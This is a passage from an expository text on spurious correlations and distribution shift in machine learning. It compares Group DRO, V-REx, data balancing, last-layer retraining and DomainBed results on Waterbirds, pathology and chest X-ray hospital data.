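Suppose the four weights start out equal, η is 0.1, and the loss is 2 in the two small groups and 0.1 in the two large ones. If the algorithm drew ten examples from each group and the losses didn't change, each small group's weight would rise to 43.5% and each large group's would fall to 6.5%. A group's influence therefore depends on its loss, not its size. As the network improves on the small groups, their weights grow more slowly.

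Sagawa and colleagues found that an earlier algorithm, which put all the weight on the worst group at each step, was unstable in some settings. They prove that if the losses are convex, the expected gap between their own version's worst-group risk and the best achievable one shrinks in proportion to 1/√T after T steps. Neural networks don't have convex losses, so the evidence that their algorithm works on them is experimental.

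In the linear model, where the losses are convex, some fixed set of group weights gives the same solution as worst-group training, but for a network there may be no such weights. Suppose one model has losses of 0 and 1 in two groups, a second has 1 and 0, and a third has 0.6 in both. The third has the lowest maximum loss, but minimising a weighted average loss never selects it, because one of the first two always has a weighted average of at most 0.5. Sagawa and colleagues give a counterexample of this kind.

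### What a low worst-group risk guarantees

No mixture of the groups can have a higher risk than the worst group, so a model with low worst-group risk on Waterbirds would also have low risk in a place where every waterbird stands on land. This guarantee does not extend to birds in a desert, or to a change in which species make up a group.

*Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) tests the second kind of change by altering the mix of species within the minority group. Worst-group accuracy fell notably for most of the existing methods it compares. It fell less for the paper's own method, which extends Group DRO to allow for shifts inside each group.

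The guarantee also depends on someone choosing suitable groups. Sagawa and colleagues tested this on CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces in which the task is to recognise blond hair and gender is the spurious feature. When defining the groups, they replaced gender with whether the person wears lipstick and added four irrelevant attributes, which gave 64 groups. Worst-group accuracy over the original four groups was 78.9%, much higher than the 37.8% for ERM but lower than the 86.7% from training with the original groups.

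### What zero training loss hides

Sagawa and colleagues compared ERM and Group DRO on Waterbirds under three training regimes:

| Training | Objective | Worst group, training | Worst group, test | Average, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | ERM | 100.0% | 60.0% | 97.3% |
| Standard | Group DRO | 100.0% | 76.9% | 97.4% |
| Strong L2 penalty | ERM | 35.7% | 21.3% | 95.7% |
| Strong L2 penalty | Group DRO | 97.5% | 84.6% | 96.6% |
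| One pass through the data | ERM | 7.1% | 6.7% | 93.8% |
| One pass through the data | Group DRO | 74.2% | 86.0% | 93.2% |

In the first two rows, both networks classify every training image correctly, including all 56 waterbirds on land, so group DRO has no group with poor training accuracy left to improve. Worst-group accuracy is poor only on new images.

Two different networks can fit every training example. One recognises the bird in every image. The other uses the background for most images and memorises the 240 whose background does not match the bird, for example by some accidental detail of each picture. On new images from the small groups, the first network still works, but the second fails because the memorised details do not recur.

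The training objective cannot distinguish between these two networks. If every group's risk is at most 0.001, then the average and the maximum are also at most 0.001, and the variance is at most 0.00000025. Even with a penalty weight of 1,000, the V-REx variance penalty would be at most 0.00025. The differences in loss that distinguished the groups have almost disappeared.

The objective can still have an effect. Under standard training, ERM and Group DRO both had a worst-group accuracy of 41.1% on CelebA, but Group DRO was 17 points better on Waterbirds. The losses are not near zero at the start of training, so the objective can probably still influence which perfect fit the network reaches.

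### Why regularisation restores the difference

An L2 penalty adds λ times the sum of the squared weights to the objective, which discourages large weights. When Sagawa and colleagues raised λ from the usual 0.0001 to 1.0 on Waterbirds, the network could no longer fit every training image, and the objective determined which ones it got wrong. With ERM, the errors were concentrated in the smallest groups, since mistakes there hardly affect the average loss. Group DRO kept worst-group training accuracy at 97.5%.

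The penalty also narrows the gap between training and test accuracy within each group, so Group DRO's good training result carries over to new images. Stopping after one pass has a similar effect, because the network has no time to memorise the exceptions. (The training accuracies in the last row are lower than the test accuracies, probably because they include predictions made early in that single pass.)

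Regularisation alone lowered ERM's worst-group accuracy from 60.0% to 21.3% with the strong penalty and to 6.7% with early stopping. The early-stopped network came close to classifying birds by background alone, and memorising the exceptions had apparently helped the unregularised network on the worst group.

Even with the strong penalty, Group DRO's training accuracy was 15.4 points above its test accuracy on the smallest group, compared with 1.0 point on the largest. Sagawa and colleagues therefore added C/√n_g to each group's loss, where n_g is the group's size. With C = 2, this adds 0.27 for the 56 waterbirds on land and 0.03 for the 3,498 landbirds on land, so Group DRO puts more weight on the small group. Worst-group accuracy rose from 84.6% to 90.5%, while average accuracy fell from 96.6% to 93.7%. Under ERM, the same terms would only add a constant to the average loss, so they would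 not affect training.

These settings were tuned on a validation set with the same balanced backgrounds as the test set, which is close to oracle selection. Sagawa and colleagues acknowledge that in a typical application the validation set would be as skewed as the training set, making tuning harder and noisier.

### A theorem about fitting every example

Wald, Yona and colleagues (2022), in *Malign Overfitting*, prove that fitting all the training data can make invariance impossible to learn, whichever objective one uses. They study linear classifiers and two training environments. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the input is

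x = y·μ_c + θ·y·μ_s + noise,

where μ_c and μ_s are perpendicular directions in a space with many more dimensions than there are training examples. The signal along μ_c is the same everywhere. The signal along μ_s is spurious, with a strength θ that is 1 in the first environment and has some other value in the second. At test time θ can be anything from −1 to 1.

Suppose a classifier responds to the two signals with strengths a and b. Its error depends on a + θb. If b is twice a, the two signals cancel at θ = −0.5 and the classifier does no better than guessing. At θ = −1 it does worse than guessing.

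The theorem concerns classifiers that get every training example right by some fixed margin, however small. Wald and colleagues show that in some versions of this problem, any such classifier learned from the data has a worst-case error of at least 50%, with probability at least 99%. In the same versions, a method that does not fit every example can make the worst-case error arbitrarily small.

A classifier that uses only μ_c would also fit the training data, so an invariant perfect fit exists, but it can't be identified from the data among the many perfect fits. In so many dimensions, a direction chosen without using the data is almost perpendicular to both signals, so the useful part of any learned classifier is a weighted sum of training examples. To fit the first environment's examples with a margin, this sum must give them a minimum weight, and each of them carries the spurious signal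 at full strength. If that signal is strong enough compared with the stable one, b is larger than a.

Wald and colleagues also give a method that avoids the problem:

1. On half of the data, fit a separate classifier in each environment.
2. On the other half, choose two numbers v_1 and v_2 for combining the classifiers, subject to an invariance condition.

Apart from noise, the two classifiers are μ_c + θ_1·μ_s and μ_c + θ_2·μ_s. With θ_1 = 1 and θ_2 = 0.5, the weights v_1 = −0.5 and v_2 = 1 cancel the spurious part and leave half of the stable part. The second step adjusts only two numbers, so it cannot fit every example, and the invariance condition still has an effect.

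In simulations with 800 examples from one environment and 100 from the other, IRM, V-REx and Group DRO had clearly better worst-case accuracy than ERM when each example had few input features. With many features, they fitted all the training data and lost this advantage, but the two-step method still worked.

Wald and colleagues found the same pattern on Waterbirds. They trained linear classifiers on features from a pretrained network, with a penalty for missing positive-class birds more often on one background than on the other. The penalty reduced this difference only with up to about 1,000 features, too few to fit every image. When used in the two-step method, the penalty reduced the difference by 20% on average, regardless of the number of features.

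The theorem is an existence result, so it doesn't show that every network with zero training error must fail. Its proof also treats the two directions as random, so the learner has no prior information about which signal is reliable. Pretraining may supply some of that information.

### Balancing the groups

A much simpler remedy is to make the groups equal in size before training. Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021), in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, tried two versions. Group subsampling discards images until every group is as small as the smallest one, which on Waterbirds leaves 224 of the 4,795 images. Group reweighting keeps all the images but draws equally often from each group. (Their table of group sizes swaps the two kinds of bird.)

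Subsampling reached a worst-group accuracy of 89.1% and reweighting 87.6%, compared with 87.1% for Group DRO in the same experiments. These differences are within the margins of error. Training on the subsample was about seven times faster than Group DRO over the four datasets tested.

Subsampling depends far less on regularisation than reweighting or Group DRO does. When Idrissi and colleagues limited the comparison to weakly regularised models, reweighting lost 12 points on average over the four datasets, Group DRO lost 10.3 and subsampling lost 1.5. A possible explanation comes from linear models. On separable data, unregularised logistic regression converges to the max-margin classifier, which depends only on the examples closest to the boundary. Reweighting with positive weights keeps those examples, whereas subsampling is likely to remove many of them.

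In the example of geometric skew, the max-margin classifier used colour because of the majority's borderline examples. If subsampling happens to delete those examples, so that the closest examples in all four groups are equally far from the boundary, the classifier ignores colour. *Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?* (2022) proves a related result for max-margin classifiers when the data have heavy tails, meaning that extreme examples are fairly common.

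Discarding data can also reduce accuracy. On MultiNLI, where the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from or contradicts another, subsampling reached 68.9% and Group DRO 78.0%. The spurious feature is negation words, which appear in only a small share of the sentences, so balancing discards a lot of data to remove a mild correlation.

Worst-group accuracy also depends on which images remain in the training set. In *Mind the Tail* (2026), a study of how to select small training sets, a random selection from Waterbirds gave a worst-group accuracy of 52.3%. A random selection with a better mix of groups gave 63.7%. Choosing difficult images with the same mix cancelled the gain, giving 52.2%.

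### How good is ERM on this dataset?

ERM's 85.5% is the most surprising of Idrissi and colleagues' results, since Sagawa and colleagues had reported 63.7% for their best ERM model. Both teams chose settings by worst-group accuracy on the balanced validation set. Idrissi and colleagues searched much more widely, trying 50 random combinations of settings, and their best ERM run used batches of four images, compared with Sagawa and colleagues' 128.

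The search required group labels for the validation images. When Idrissi and colleagues chose models by average validation accuracy instead, worst-group accuracy across the four datasets fell by an average of 15.6 points for ERM and 14.9 for Group DRO. They conclude that group labels matter more for choosing a model than for training it. On Waterbirds, at least, their results support this, because using group labels in training raised worst-group accuracy by less than four points over a well-tuned ERM.

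### Retraining only the last layer

A network for classification computes a list of features from the image and combines them linearly in its last layer. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) asked which of the two parts causes the failure. They trained networks with ERM on versions of Waterbirds and tested them both on normal images and on the same birds against a plain grey background:

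| Training images with matching background | Worst group, normal images | Worst group, grey background |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| 100% | 38.4% | 94% |

The networks in the last two rows recognise the birds almost as well as the one trained on balanced data when the background is removed. Their features therefore contain the stable information, but the last layer gives too much weight to the background. Kirichenko and colleagues found that the network's score for an image is close to the sum of a score for the bird and a score for the background. If a waterbird contributes 2 towards the right answer and a forest contributes 3 towards the wrong one, the network answers "landbird", although it would answer correctly on a grey background.

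Their remedy, deep feature reweighting, keeps the features and replaces the last layer with a logistic regression, fitted on a small set of validation images in which all four groups are equally common. Fitting the new layer on images already used to train the network worked less well, perhaps because memorised details make those images look easier than new ones. As in Wald and colleagues' two-step method, a small model learns from fresh data how to combine existing features.

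Worst-group accuracy rose from 74.9% to 92.9%, while average accuracy fell from 98.1% to 94.2%. The worst-group results of the main methods on Waterbirds are as follows:

| Method | Sagawa and colleagues | Idrissi and colleagues | Kirichenko and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 63.7% | 85.5% | 74.9% |
| Group reweighting | 88.0% | 87.6% | – |
| Group subsampling | – | 89.1% | – |
| Group DRO | 91.4% | 87.1% | – |
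| Last-layer retraining | – | – | 92.9% |

ERM's results differ by 22 points between the papers, while the four remedies all lie within six points of each other.

Kirichenko and colleagues also trained networks from scratch, to test whether ERM can learn such features itself or only preserves those learned from ImageNet. Each image had an easy digit in the top half and a harder object in the bottom half. When the digit matched the label in every training image, the networks classified images by the digit alone and had a worst-group accuracy of 0%. A logistic regression on their features still recovered the object with high accuracy when it was another digit or an item of clothing. It was less accurate when the object was a car or truck, which is much harder to recognise than a digit. When the correlation between digit and label was 95% or 99%, all the objects were recoverable.

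Retraining the last layer is not always enough. On images where shape and texture conflict, a network trained on ImageNet classified by shape 21.4% of the time. Retraining its last layer on images without normal texture raised this to 34.0%, but training the whole network on such images raised it to 81.4%.

### Working with fewer group labels

Labelling the background of every image is expensive, and someone must first know that the background is the problem. *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (2026) sorts existing methods by whether they need group labels for training, only for validation, or not at all. Most methods still need group labels. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) compared several correction methods, and all but one required them.

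Just Train Twice, a method from 2021, trains a network briefly with ERM, then trains a second network that sees the first one's misclassified images more often. The method relies on these images belonging to the small groups, where background and bird conflict. Kirichenko and colleagues cite a worst-group accuracy of 86.7% for it. Idrissi and colleagues measured 85.6%, no better than well-tuned ERM, and the method still needed group labels for validation.

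Training on a network's mistakes can emphasise labelling errors, because the network also tends to get mislabelled images wrong. Waterbirds has some mislabelled images, and *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* includes a test on a corrected version of the dataset. *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026) proposes a way of weighting examples that is meant to handle both spurious correlations and wrong labels.

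Any reweighting method needs at least a few images that break the correlation. *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (2026) removed the two small groups from the training set, and nearly all the existing methods it tested got worse. The exception was a method that uses outlines of the birds to create new combinations of bird and background.

*Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (2026) reports a worst-group accuracy above 90% in this setting, where ERM reached 38.4% in Kirichenko and colleagues' experiment. The method uses no labels for the small groups. It learns features that don't depend on the background, with the help of vision-language models, which learn from images together with text. The information that birds and backgrounds are separate presumably comes from those models, since the training images no longer contain it.

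A newer method reweights classifiers instead of examples. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Chaos Is a LADDER*, fit one classifier for each training environment and record the distribution of "style" features, such as habitat or lighting, in each. For a new environment, they measure the distance d between its style distribution and each recorded one, then weight each classifier in proportion to exp(−d/τ), where τ is a constant, so that classifiers from the closest environments get the most weight. With two training environments at distances of 1 and 2 and τ = 1, the classifiers get weights of 0.73 and 0.27.

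This method allows the right prediction for the same object to differ between environments, which a single invariant classifier cannot do. It also needs a batch of unlabelled images from the new environment, which strict domain generalisation rules out. Jiang and colleagues tested it on satellite and camera-trap images rather than Waterbirds. They report gains in overall accuracy and in accuracy averaged over groups, neither of which measures performance in the worst group.

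## Models moved from one hospital to another

Colored MNIST and Waterbirds each contain one spurious feature, and researchers chose how strongly it predicts the label. Hospitals differ in several ways at once, and researchers did not choose these differences. Hospitals stain tissue differently, use different scanners, treat different patients and record diagnoses by different rules. A model is often less accurate at a new hospital, but researchers cannot tell from the size of the drop which difference caused it.

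### Tumour detection in Camelyon17

*WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) presents ten datasets in which the shift between training and test data arises in real use. One of them, Camelyon17, contains images of lymph node tissue from breast cancer patients at five Dutch hospitals. Pathologists had outlined the tumours on 50 slides, ten from each hospital, and Koh and colleagues cut the slides into about 450,000 small patches. The task is to decide whether the centre of a patch contains tumour.

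Three hospitals supply the patches for training, a fourth for choosing settings, and a fifth for the final test. Koh and colleagues picked the fifth because its patches looked the most distinctive. They also balanced the data so that half of each hospital's patches contain tumour. Knowing the hospital therefore does not help to guess the label.

A standard image network was trained from scratch with ten random seeds per method, and the figures are mean accuracies with standard deviations across seeds. CORAL, the third alternative to ERM in the table, penalises differences in the means and covariances of features between environments.

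| Method | Training hospitals | Validation hospital | Test hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 93.2 ± 5.2% | 84.9 ± 3.1% | 70.3 ± 6.4% |
| Group DRO | 93.7 ± 5.2% | 85.5 ± 2.2% | 68.4 ± 7.3% |
| IRM | 91.6 ± 7.7% | 86.2 ± 1.4% | 64.2 ± 8.1% |
| CORAL | 95.4 ± 3.6% | 86.2 ± 1.4% | 59.5 ± 7.7% |

Guessing would score 50%, so ERM lost more than half of its advantage over guessing at the test hospital. The three alternatives did slightly better than ERM at the validation hospital and worse at the test hospital. With ten seeds, Group DRO's deficit is within the margin of error, but CORAL's deficit of almost 11 points exceeds it. For both IRM and CORAL, the search selected the smallest penalty weight available.

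*Improving Out-of-Distribution Robustness via Selective Augmentation* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2022) added V-REx to this comparison. V-REx scored 71.5 ± 8.3%, which is 1.2 points above ERM, but that lead is only about a third of the standard error of the difference. The paper's own method, which trains on blends of two images with the same label, scored 77.1%.

Two ERM runs that differ only in their random seed would typically differ by about 7 points at the test hospital, more than the gap between ERM's average and that of either Group DRO or IRM. Koh and colleagues point out that some runs do well at both old and new hospitals, but that nobody can reliably identify them using the training and validation data.

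The 23-point drop probably overstates the effect of changing hospitals. The 93.2% was measured on patches from the same slides as the training patches, and neighbouring patches overlap, so accuracy on new slides from those hospitals may well be lower. In a cleaner comparison, Koh and colleagues moved one of the test hospital's ten slides into the training set, which added less than 2% to the training data. Accuracy on the other nine slides rose from 71.0% to 82.9%. At least 11.9 points of the drop therefore seem to come from the lack of training data from this hospital, not from harder patches.

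Since the hospital does not predict the label in this dataset, ERM must fail for another reason. For example, if tumour tissue is a darker purple than normal tissue at every training hospital, the network may learn a threshold for darkness. If the new hospital stains everything darker, the network will then classify normal tissue there as tumour. *A Distributional Robustness Margin For Pathology Foundation Models* (2026) includes example images in which tissue of the same biological class is markedly more purple at one of the five hospitals than at another.

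Koh and colleagues cite earlier evidence that staining is the main source of variation between these hospitals. In that work, randomly altering the colours of training images closed the accuracy gap on a related dataset from the same slides. One track of Koh and colleagues' leaderboard bans such techniques because it is meant to test general methods. A developer who knows that staining is the problem has no reason to avoid them.

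### Pathology foundation models

These scores are dated because they come from networks trained from scratch on a single dataset. Many pathology systems now start from a foundation model, a large network pretrained on a huge collection of tissue images, whose features are used for many tasks. The pretraining data cover far more hospitals than Camelyon17 does, but pretraining has not removed the problem.

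*Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025) tested ten such models and found that all strongly encode the medical centre. Their features predicted the centre more accurately than the tissue or cancer type. When classifiers built on these features got the cancer type wrong, the errors came from images of other cancer types from the same centre. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025) describes a later evaluation of 20 models by Kömen and colleagues, in which none was fully robust, though models with more training data tended to be more robust. Standardising the stain colours and correcting the features for each centre still left performance drops between centres.

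The newest work changes the foundation models themselves. In *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning*, Filiot, Thaeter and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned ten models to be less sensitive to staining and scanners. This raised their average robustness index, which is high when the images closest to each other in feature space share their biology rather than their hospital, from 0.72 to 0.87.

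The change was largest on Camelyon tissue, where one model had an index of 0.02 before fine-tuning. Its features grouped the images by scanner, regardless of whether the tissue contained tumour. Three hospitals that used the same scanner model formed one cluster, and the other two each formed their own. After fine-tuning, the index was 0.70 and the clusters largely matched tumour status, although the fine-tuning data included none of the five hospitals. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) also reports gains for every model it tested, with scores levelling off near 0.9.

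Filiot and colleagues work for Waiv, the company that released two of the tuned models, so independent tests would be valuable. The index does not measure how accurate a tumour detector would be at a new hospital. A classifier can learn to ignore hospital information in its features, much as retrained last layers on Waterbirds relied less on the background, but it needs training data in which hospital and label are not linked.

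### Hospital identity as a predictor of pneumonia

In ordinary hospital data, the hospital and the diagnosis are usually linked. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) collected 158,323 chest X-rays from three American sources for *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*. The share labelled as pneumonia was 34.2% at Mount Sinai Hospital, 1.2% at the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and 1.0% in an Indiana network.

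A neural network could identify the source of an image from the image alone, with over 99.9% accuracy for Mount Sinai and NIH. One clue was a metal token that technicians place at the edge of the picture. Covering the token would not have hidden the source, because most regions of a typical NIH image were enough on their own to identify it.

This cue lowers the average loss even for a model that uses no information from the lungs. If such a model predicts the pooled rate, 10.3%, for every image from Mount Sinai and NIH, its cross-entropy is 0.331. If it instead predicts 34.2% for Mount Sinai images and 1.2% for NIH images, its cross-entropy falls to 0.224. ERM therefore strongly favours models that learn where an image came from.

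A network that also examines the lungs should combine that evidence with the cue to which hospital the patient is from. The odds of pneumonia are about 43 times higher at Mount Sinai than at NIH. If a shadow on the lung multiplies the odds by ten, an NIH patient with the shadow has an 11% probability of pneumonia, while a Mount Sinai patient with no informative signs has a 34% probability. These probabilities are correct for the two hospitals, but the hospital cue they depend on is not valid evidence at a third.

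Zech and colleagues measured performance by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen patient with pneumonia gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, while ranking patients by hospital alone gave 0.861 on the pooled test data.

| Test data | Trained on NIH | Trained on Mount Sinai | Trained on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.717 | 0.733 |
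| Mount Sinai | 0.695 | 0.802 | 0.805 |
| NIH and Mount Sinai pooled | 0.773 | 0.862 | 0.931 |
| Indiana | 0.725 | 0.756 | 0.815 |

The pooled test score of 0.931 was badly misleading. Much of it comes from ranking Mount Sinai patients above NIH patients, which doesn't help a doctor at either hospital. Within each training hospital, the same model scored only 0.733 and 0.805, so the fall from 0.931 to 0.815 at Indiana exaggerates the failure to generalise. Pooling the training data did no visible harm. The jointly trained model had the highest score of the three at Indiana, although Indiana had only 39 pneumonia cases and the 95% interval runs from 0.745 to 0.885.

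To isolate the effect of disease rates, Zech and colleagues drew 10,000 patients from each of the two hospitals and varied only how the cases were divided between them:

| Pneumonia rate, NIH | Pneumonia rate, Mount Sinai | AUC, pooled test data | AUC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.849 | 0.683 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

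The pooled AUC rose as the imbalance grew in either direction, which is strong evidence that the networks used the hospital as a cue. The evidence of harm at Indiana is weaker. The AUC there fell as the imbalance grew, but the confidence intervals for its highest and lowest values overlap. Adding the same amount to every Indiana patient's score would not change Indiana's AUC, so a real decline would mean that the cue varied among Indiana's images or that the networks had learned less about lungs.

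### More hospitals or a different objective

*From Single-Hospital to Multi-Centre Applications* (Rockenschaub, Hilbert and colleagues, 2023) directly compares collecting more data with changing the training objective in intensive care. It uses records of more than 300,000 stays from four sources: a Dutch hospital, a Swiss hospital, an American hospital and eICU, which covers 208 American hospitals. Networks predicted death, acute kidney injury and sepsis from vital signs and laboratory results.

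When a kidney-injury model trained only on data from the Dutch hospital was moved to eICU, its AUC fell by 0.210 to about 0.675. Training with ERM on the three sources other than eICU gave an AUC of 0.804 on eICU, about 0.13 higher. Replacing ERM with Group DRO on the same three sources raised the AUC by another 0.011, to 0.815.

This is the most extreme case in the study. Training on pooled data usually worked only about as well as training on the best single source, but a developer does not know in advance which source that will be.

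The next table gives the AUC at a source left out of training, averaged over the four possible choices of that source:

| Method | Death | Kidney injury | Sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.818 | 0.795 | 0.747 |
| Group DRO | 0.825 | 0.798 | 0.740 |
| CORAL | 0.816 | 0.777 | 0.744 |
| V-REx | 0.814 | 0.740 | 0.691 |

V-REx produced the largest single improvement in the study, raising the kidney-injury score at the Swiss hospital from 0.683 to 0.754. On the same task, it lowered the score at eICU from 0.804 to 0.656. Rockenschaub and colleagues tried ten random combinations of settings and used validation data from the training hospitals to choose among them. A wider search might have helped V-REx, but they tested every method under the same conditions, which a real developer would also face.

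AUC also doesn't detect errors in the predicted probabilities, because it measures only how well a model ranks patients. Pooled models frequently overestimated risks at the new source even when they ranked patients well. A hospital that acts on the predicted probability would first have to recalibrate the model with its own data.

### Which differences a penalty on risks could address

Differences in staining and equipment are the most promising case for V-REx, because the tissue's appearance changes while its relation to the diagnosis stays the same. Reliance on a feature that depends on the stain may then lead to unequal risks across the training hospitals. This requires the training hospitals to differ in the relevant way, but three of the five Camelyon hospitals share a scanner model. If the test hospital is one of the other two, the three training hospitals cover at most two scanner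 models, and none of them uses the test hospital's model.

When disease rates differ between hospitals, the V-REx penalty can favour a model that uses the hospital cue. A model that predicts a 10.3% chance of disease for every chest X-ray has a cross-entropy of 0.85 at Mount Sinai and 0.13 at NIH. Using the hospital cue changes these to 0.64 and 0.07, which lowers both risks and narrows the gap between them. The model with the cue therefore has a lower V-REx objective than the constant 10.3% prediction at any penalty weight. Once the weight exceeds about 8, predicting 50% for every patient gives an even lower objective, because the cross-entropy is then 0.69 at both hospitals. Sampling the training data so that every hospital has the same disease rate removes this advantage of the cue, as in the balanced cohort of Zech and colleagues.

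Mount Sinai's patients were on average 16 years older than NIH's, and most of its X-rays came from portable machines, which hospitals use for inpatients too unstable to move. ERM can handle this difference by itself if illness looks the same in both populations and the training data cover both. Sicker patients may still be harder to diagnose, and a penalty would then count that difficulty as a fault in the model.

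Hospitals can label the same condition differently. The software that labelled Mount Sinai's X-rays counted a case as positive if the radiologist mentioned pneumonia as a possibility, while the other two X-ray sources were stricter. In the intensive-care data, two sources had little or no microbiology, so Rockenschaub and colleagues defined suspected infection there by antibiotics alone. When two hospitals would label the same patient differently, no single prediction can match both labels, and equalising the risks only spreads the error between the hospitals. The remedy is to agree on a definition and relabel the data.

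These causes also interact. Zech and colleagues attribute Mount Sinai's high pneumonia rate to both its patients and its labelling, and they could not separate their effects.

### Unequal difficulty

Even without any spurious feature, cases at some hospitals are harder to predict than at others. In the intensive-care data, 15.8% of the eligible patients died at the Dutch hospital and 5.5% in eICU. Predicting the local death rate for every patient gives a cross-entropy of 0.44 at the Dutch hospital and 0.21 in eICU. A model with equal risks in both might have to predict worse than necessary in eICU, much as V-REx does in the linear model when the noise in Y varies.

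Koh and colleagues recommend measuring how much a shift lowers performance by holding the test data fixed and changing only the training data. This separates the effect of training elsewhere from the difficulty of the test data. In the chest X-ray results, the Mount Sinai model's AUC fell from 0.802 on its own hospital's images to 0.717 on NIH images, a loss of 0.085. A model trained at NIH scored 0.750 on the NIH images, so training elsewhere explains just 0.033 of the loss. Most of the rest reflects how hard the NIH images are to rank.

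If one hospital's cases are easier to predict than another's, the difference can also hide a drop in performance caused by the move. A sepsis model trained on eICU scored 0.749 on eICU data and 0.769 at the American hospital, so it seemed to transfer without loss, but a model trained at that hospital scored 0.824 there.

Koh and colleagues found a clear example outside medicine, in records of police stops in New York, where the task was to predict whether a person stopped on suspicion of carrying a weapon had one. Performance differed greatly between racial groups and between locations, but training separate models for the groups with the worst performance did not reduce the differences. The researchers concluded that the data for those groups were noisier, possibly because of biased policing.

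Subtracting a baseline from each hospital's risk, as Arjovsky and colleagues discuss, could correct for differences in difficulty between hospitals. With enough labelled data, the baseline could be the risk of a separate model trained at that hospital, but that model might use local shortcuts. At Mount Sinai, Zech and colleagues' network could distinguish without error between portable X-rays taken on the wards and those taken in the emergency department, and the pneumonia rates were 41.1% and 32.8% respectively. A model trained only at Mount Sinai could use this difference to lower its risk, so the baseline would be too low for any model that used only the appearance of the lungs.

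## DomainBed: comparisons in which no method clearly beat ERM

In the hospital studies, methods designed for shift rarely beat ERM by a clear margin. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz found much the same with images. They had noticed that papers on domain generalisation used different networks, image processing and ways of choosing settings, so a new method's lead over ERM could come from any of these. In 2020 they built DomainBed, a software testbed that gives every method the same data, networks and amount of tuning.

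### How DomainBed works

The first version of DomainBed has seven image datasets. Colored MNIST and Rotated MNIST are variants of MNIST, and the six environments in Rotated MNIST show the digits at angles from 0 to 75 degrees. VLCS combines four collections of photographs. PACS contains photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same kinds of object, and the environments in Office-Home and DomainNet are also mostly styles of picture. Terra Incognita uses Beery and colleagues' camera-trap images, with each location as an environment.

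For each method and dataset, DomainBed goes through these steps:

1. Hold out one environment for testing and set aside 20% of the data in each of the others.
2. Draw 20 random combinations of settings and train a network with each.
3. Choose one of the 20 networks by a fixed rule and measure its accuracy in the held-out environment.
4. Repeat this for every environment in the dataset and average the results.

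Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz repeated the whole study three times with new random settings, so their error bars include variation from the random hyperparameter search. In total, they trained 45,900 networks. They trained a small convolutional network for the two MNIST datasets and fine-tuned a ResNet-50 for the other five. For those five, they randomly cropped, flipped and recoloured the training images, and turned one in ten grey. They left the MNIST images unaltered because they already knew which alteration would solve the task.

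### The scores

With settings chosen on the training environments, ERM averaged 67.0% accuracy, and the eight alternatives ranged from 65.5% to 67.2%. The table shows ERM and three of the alternatives. The V-REx scores come from *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation*.

| Dataset | ERM | IRM | Group DRO | CORAL | V-REx |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | 52.0% | 51.8% | 52.0% | 51.7% | 52.1% |
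| Rotated MNIST | 98.0% | 97.9% | 98.1% | 98.1% | – |
| VLCS | 77.4% | 78.1% | 77.2% | 77.7% | 77.9% |
| PACS | 85.7% | 84.4% | 84.1% | 86.0% | 85.8% |
| Office-Home | 67.5% | 66.6% | 66.9% | 68.6% | 66.7% |
| Terra Incognita | 47.2% | 47.9% | 47.0% | 46.4% | – |
| DomainNet | 41.2% | 35.7% | 33.7% | 41.8% | – |
| Average | 67.0% | 66.0% | 65.5% | 67.2% | – |

IRM and Group DRO trailed ERM mostly because of DomainNet, where they scored 5.5 and 7.5 points lower. Their averages on the other six datasets were within half a point of ERM's. The published version of the study extended the comparison to fourteen algorithms, and Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz again found none that beat ERM by more than one point.

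Krueger and colleagues tested V-REx themselves, using DomainBed's most common selection rule. They had enough computing power for only the four datasets that needed the least computation, and they copied the other methods' scores from DomainBed. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* reports that V-REx scored higher than ERM on three of the four datasets and lower on Office-Home. Their average scores differ by less than 0.1 points.

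The training recipe made far more difference than the penalty. In their review of earlier results, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz list an accuracy of 71.1% for risk extrapolation on PACS, almost 15 points below its score in DomainBed. ERM reached 85.7% with DomainBed's recipe and no penalty. It also beat the best published result on all four datasets they compared, including Office-Home, where it led by 2 points. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz add that this does not refute the earlier methods, some of which might still improve on ERM if they used the same techniques.

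### Choosing settings without the test environment

Anyone training with V-REx has to choose a penalty weight without knowing the test environment. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz argue that a method is incomplete without a rule for making such choices, and they compare three rules.

**Training-environment validation** pools held-out data from the training environments and picks the network with the highest accuracy on it. It assumes that test examples resemble training examples.

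**Leave-one-environment-out cross-validation** trains several networks with each combination of settings, leaving out a different training environment each time, and measures each network's accuracy in the environment left out. The settings with the highest average accuracy are then used to train a final network on all the training environments. This method assumes that training and test environments are random draws from one population.

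**Oracle selection** uses labelled data from the test environment. DomainBed limits it to 20 evaluations on that data per search, one at the end of training for each combination of settings. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz do not consider it a valid way to benchmark methods, though it gives some idea of what a method could achieve with better selection.

On Colored MNIST the choice of rule matters more than the choice of method:

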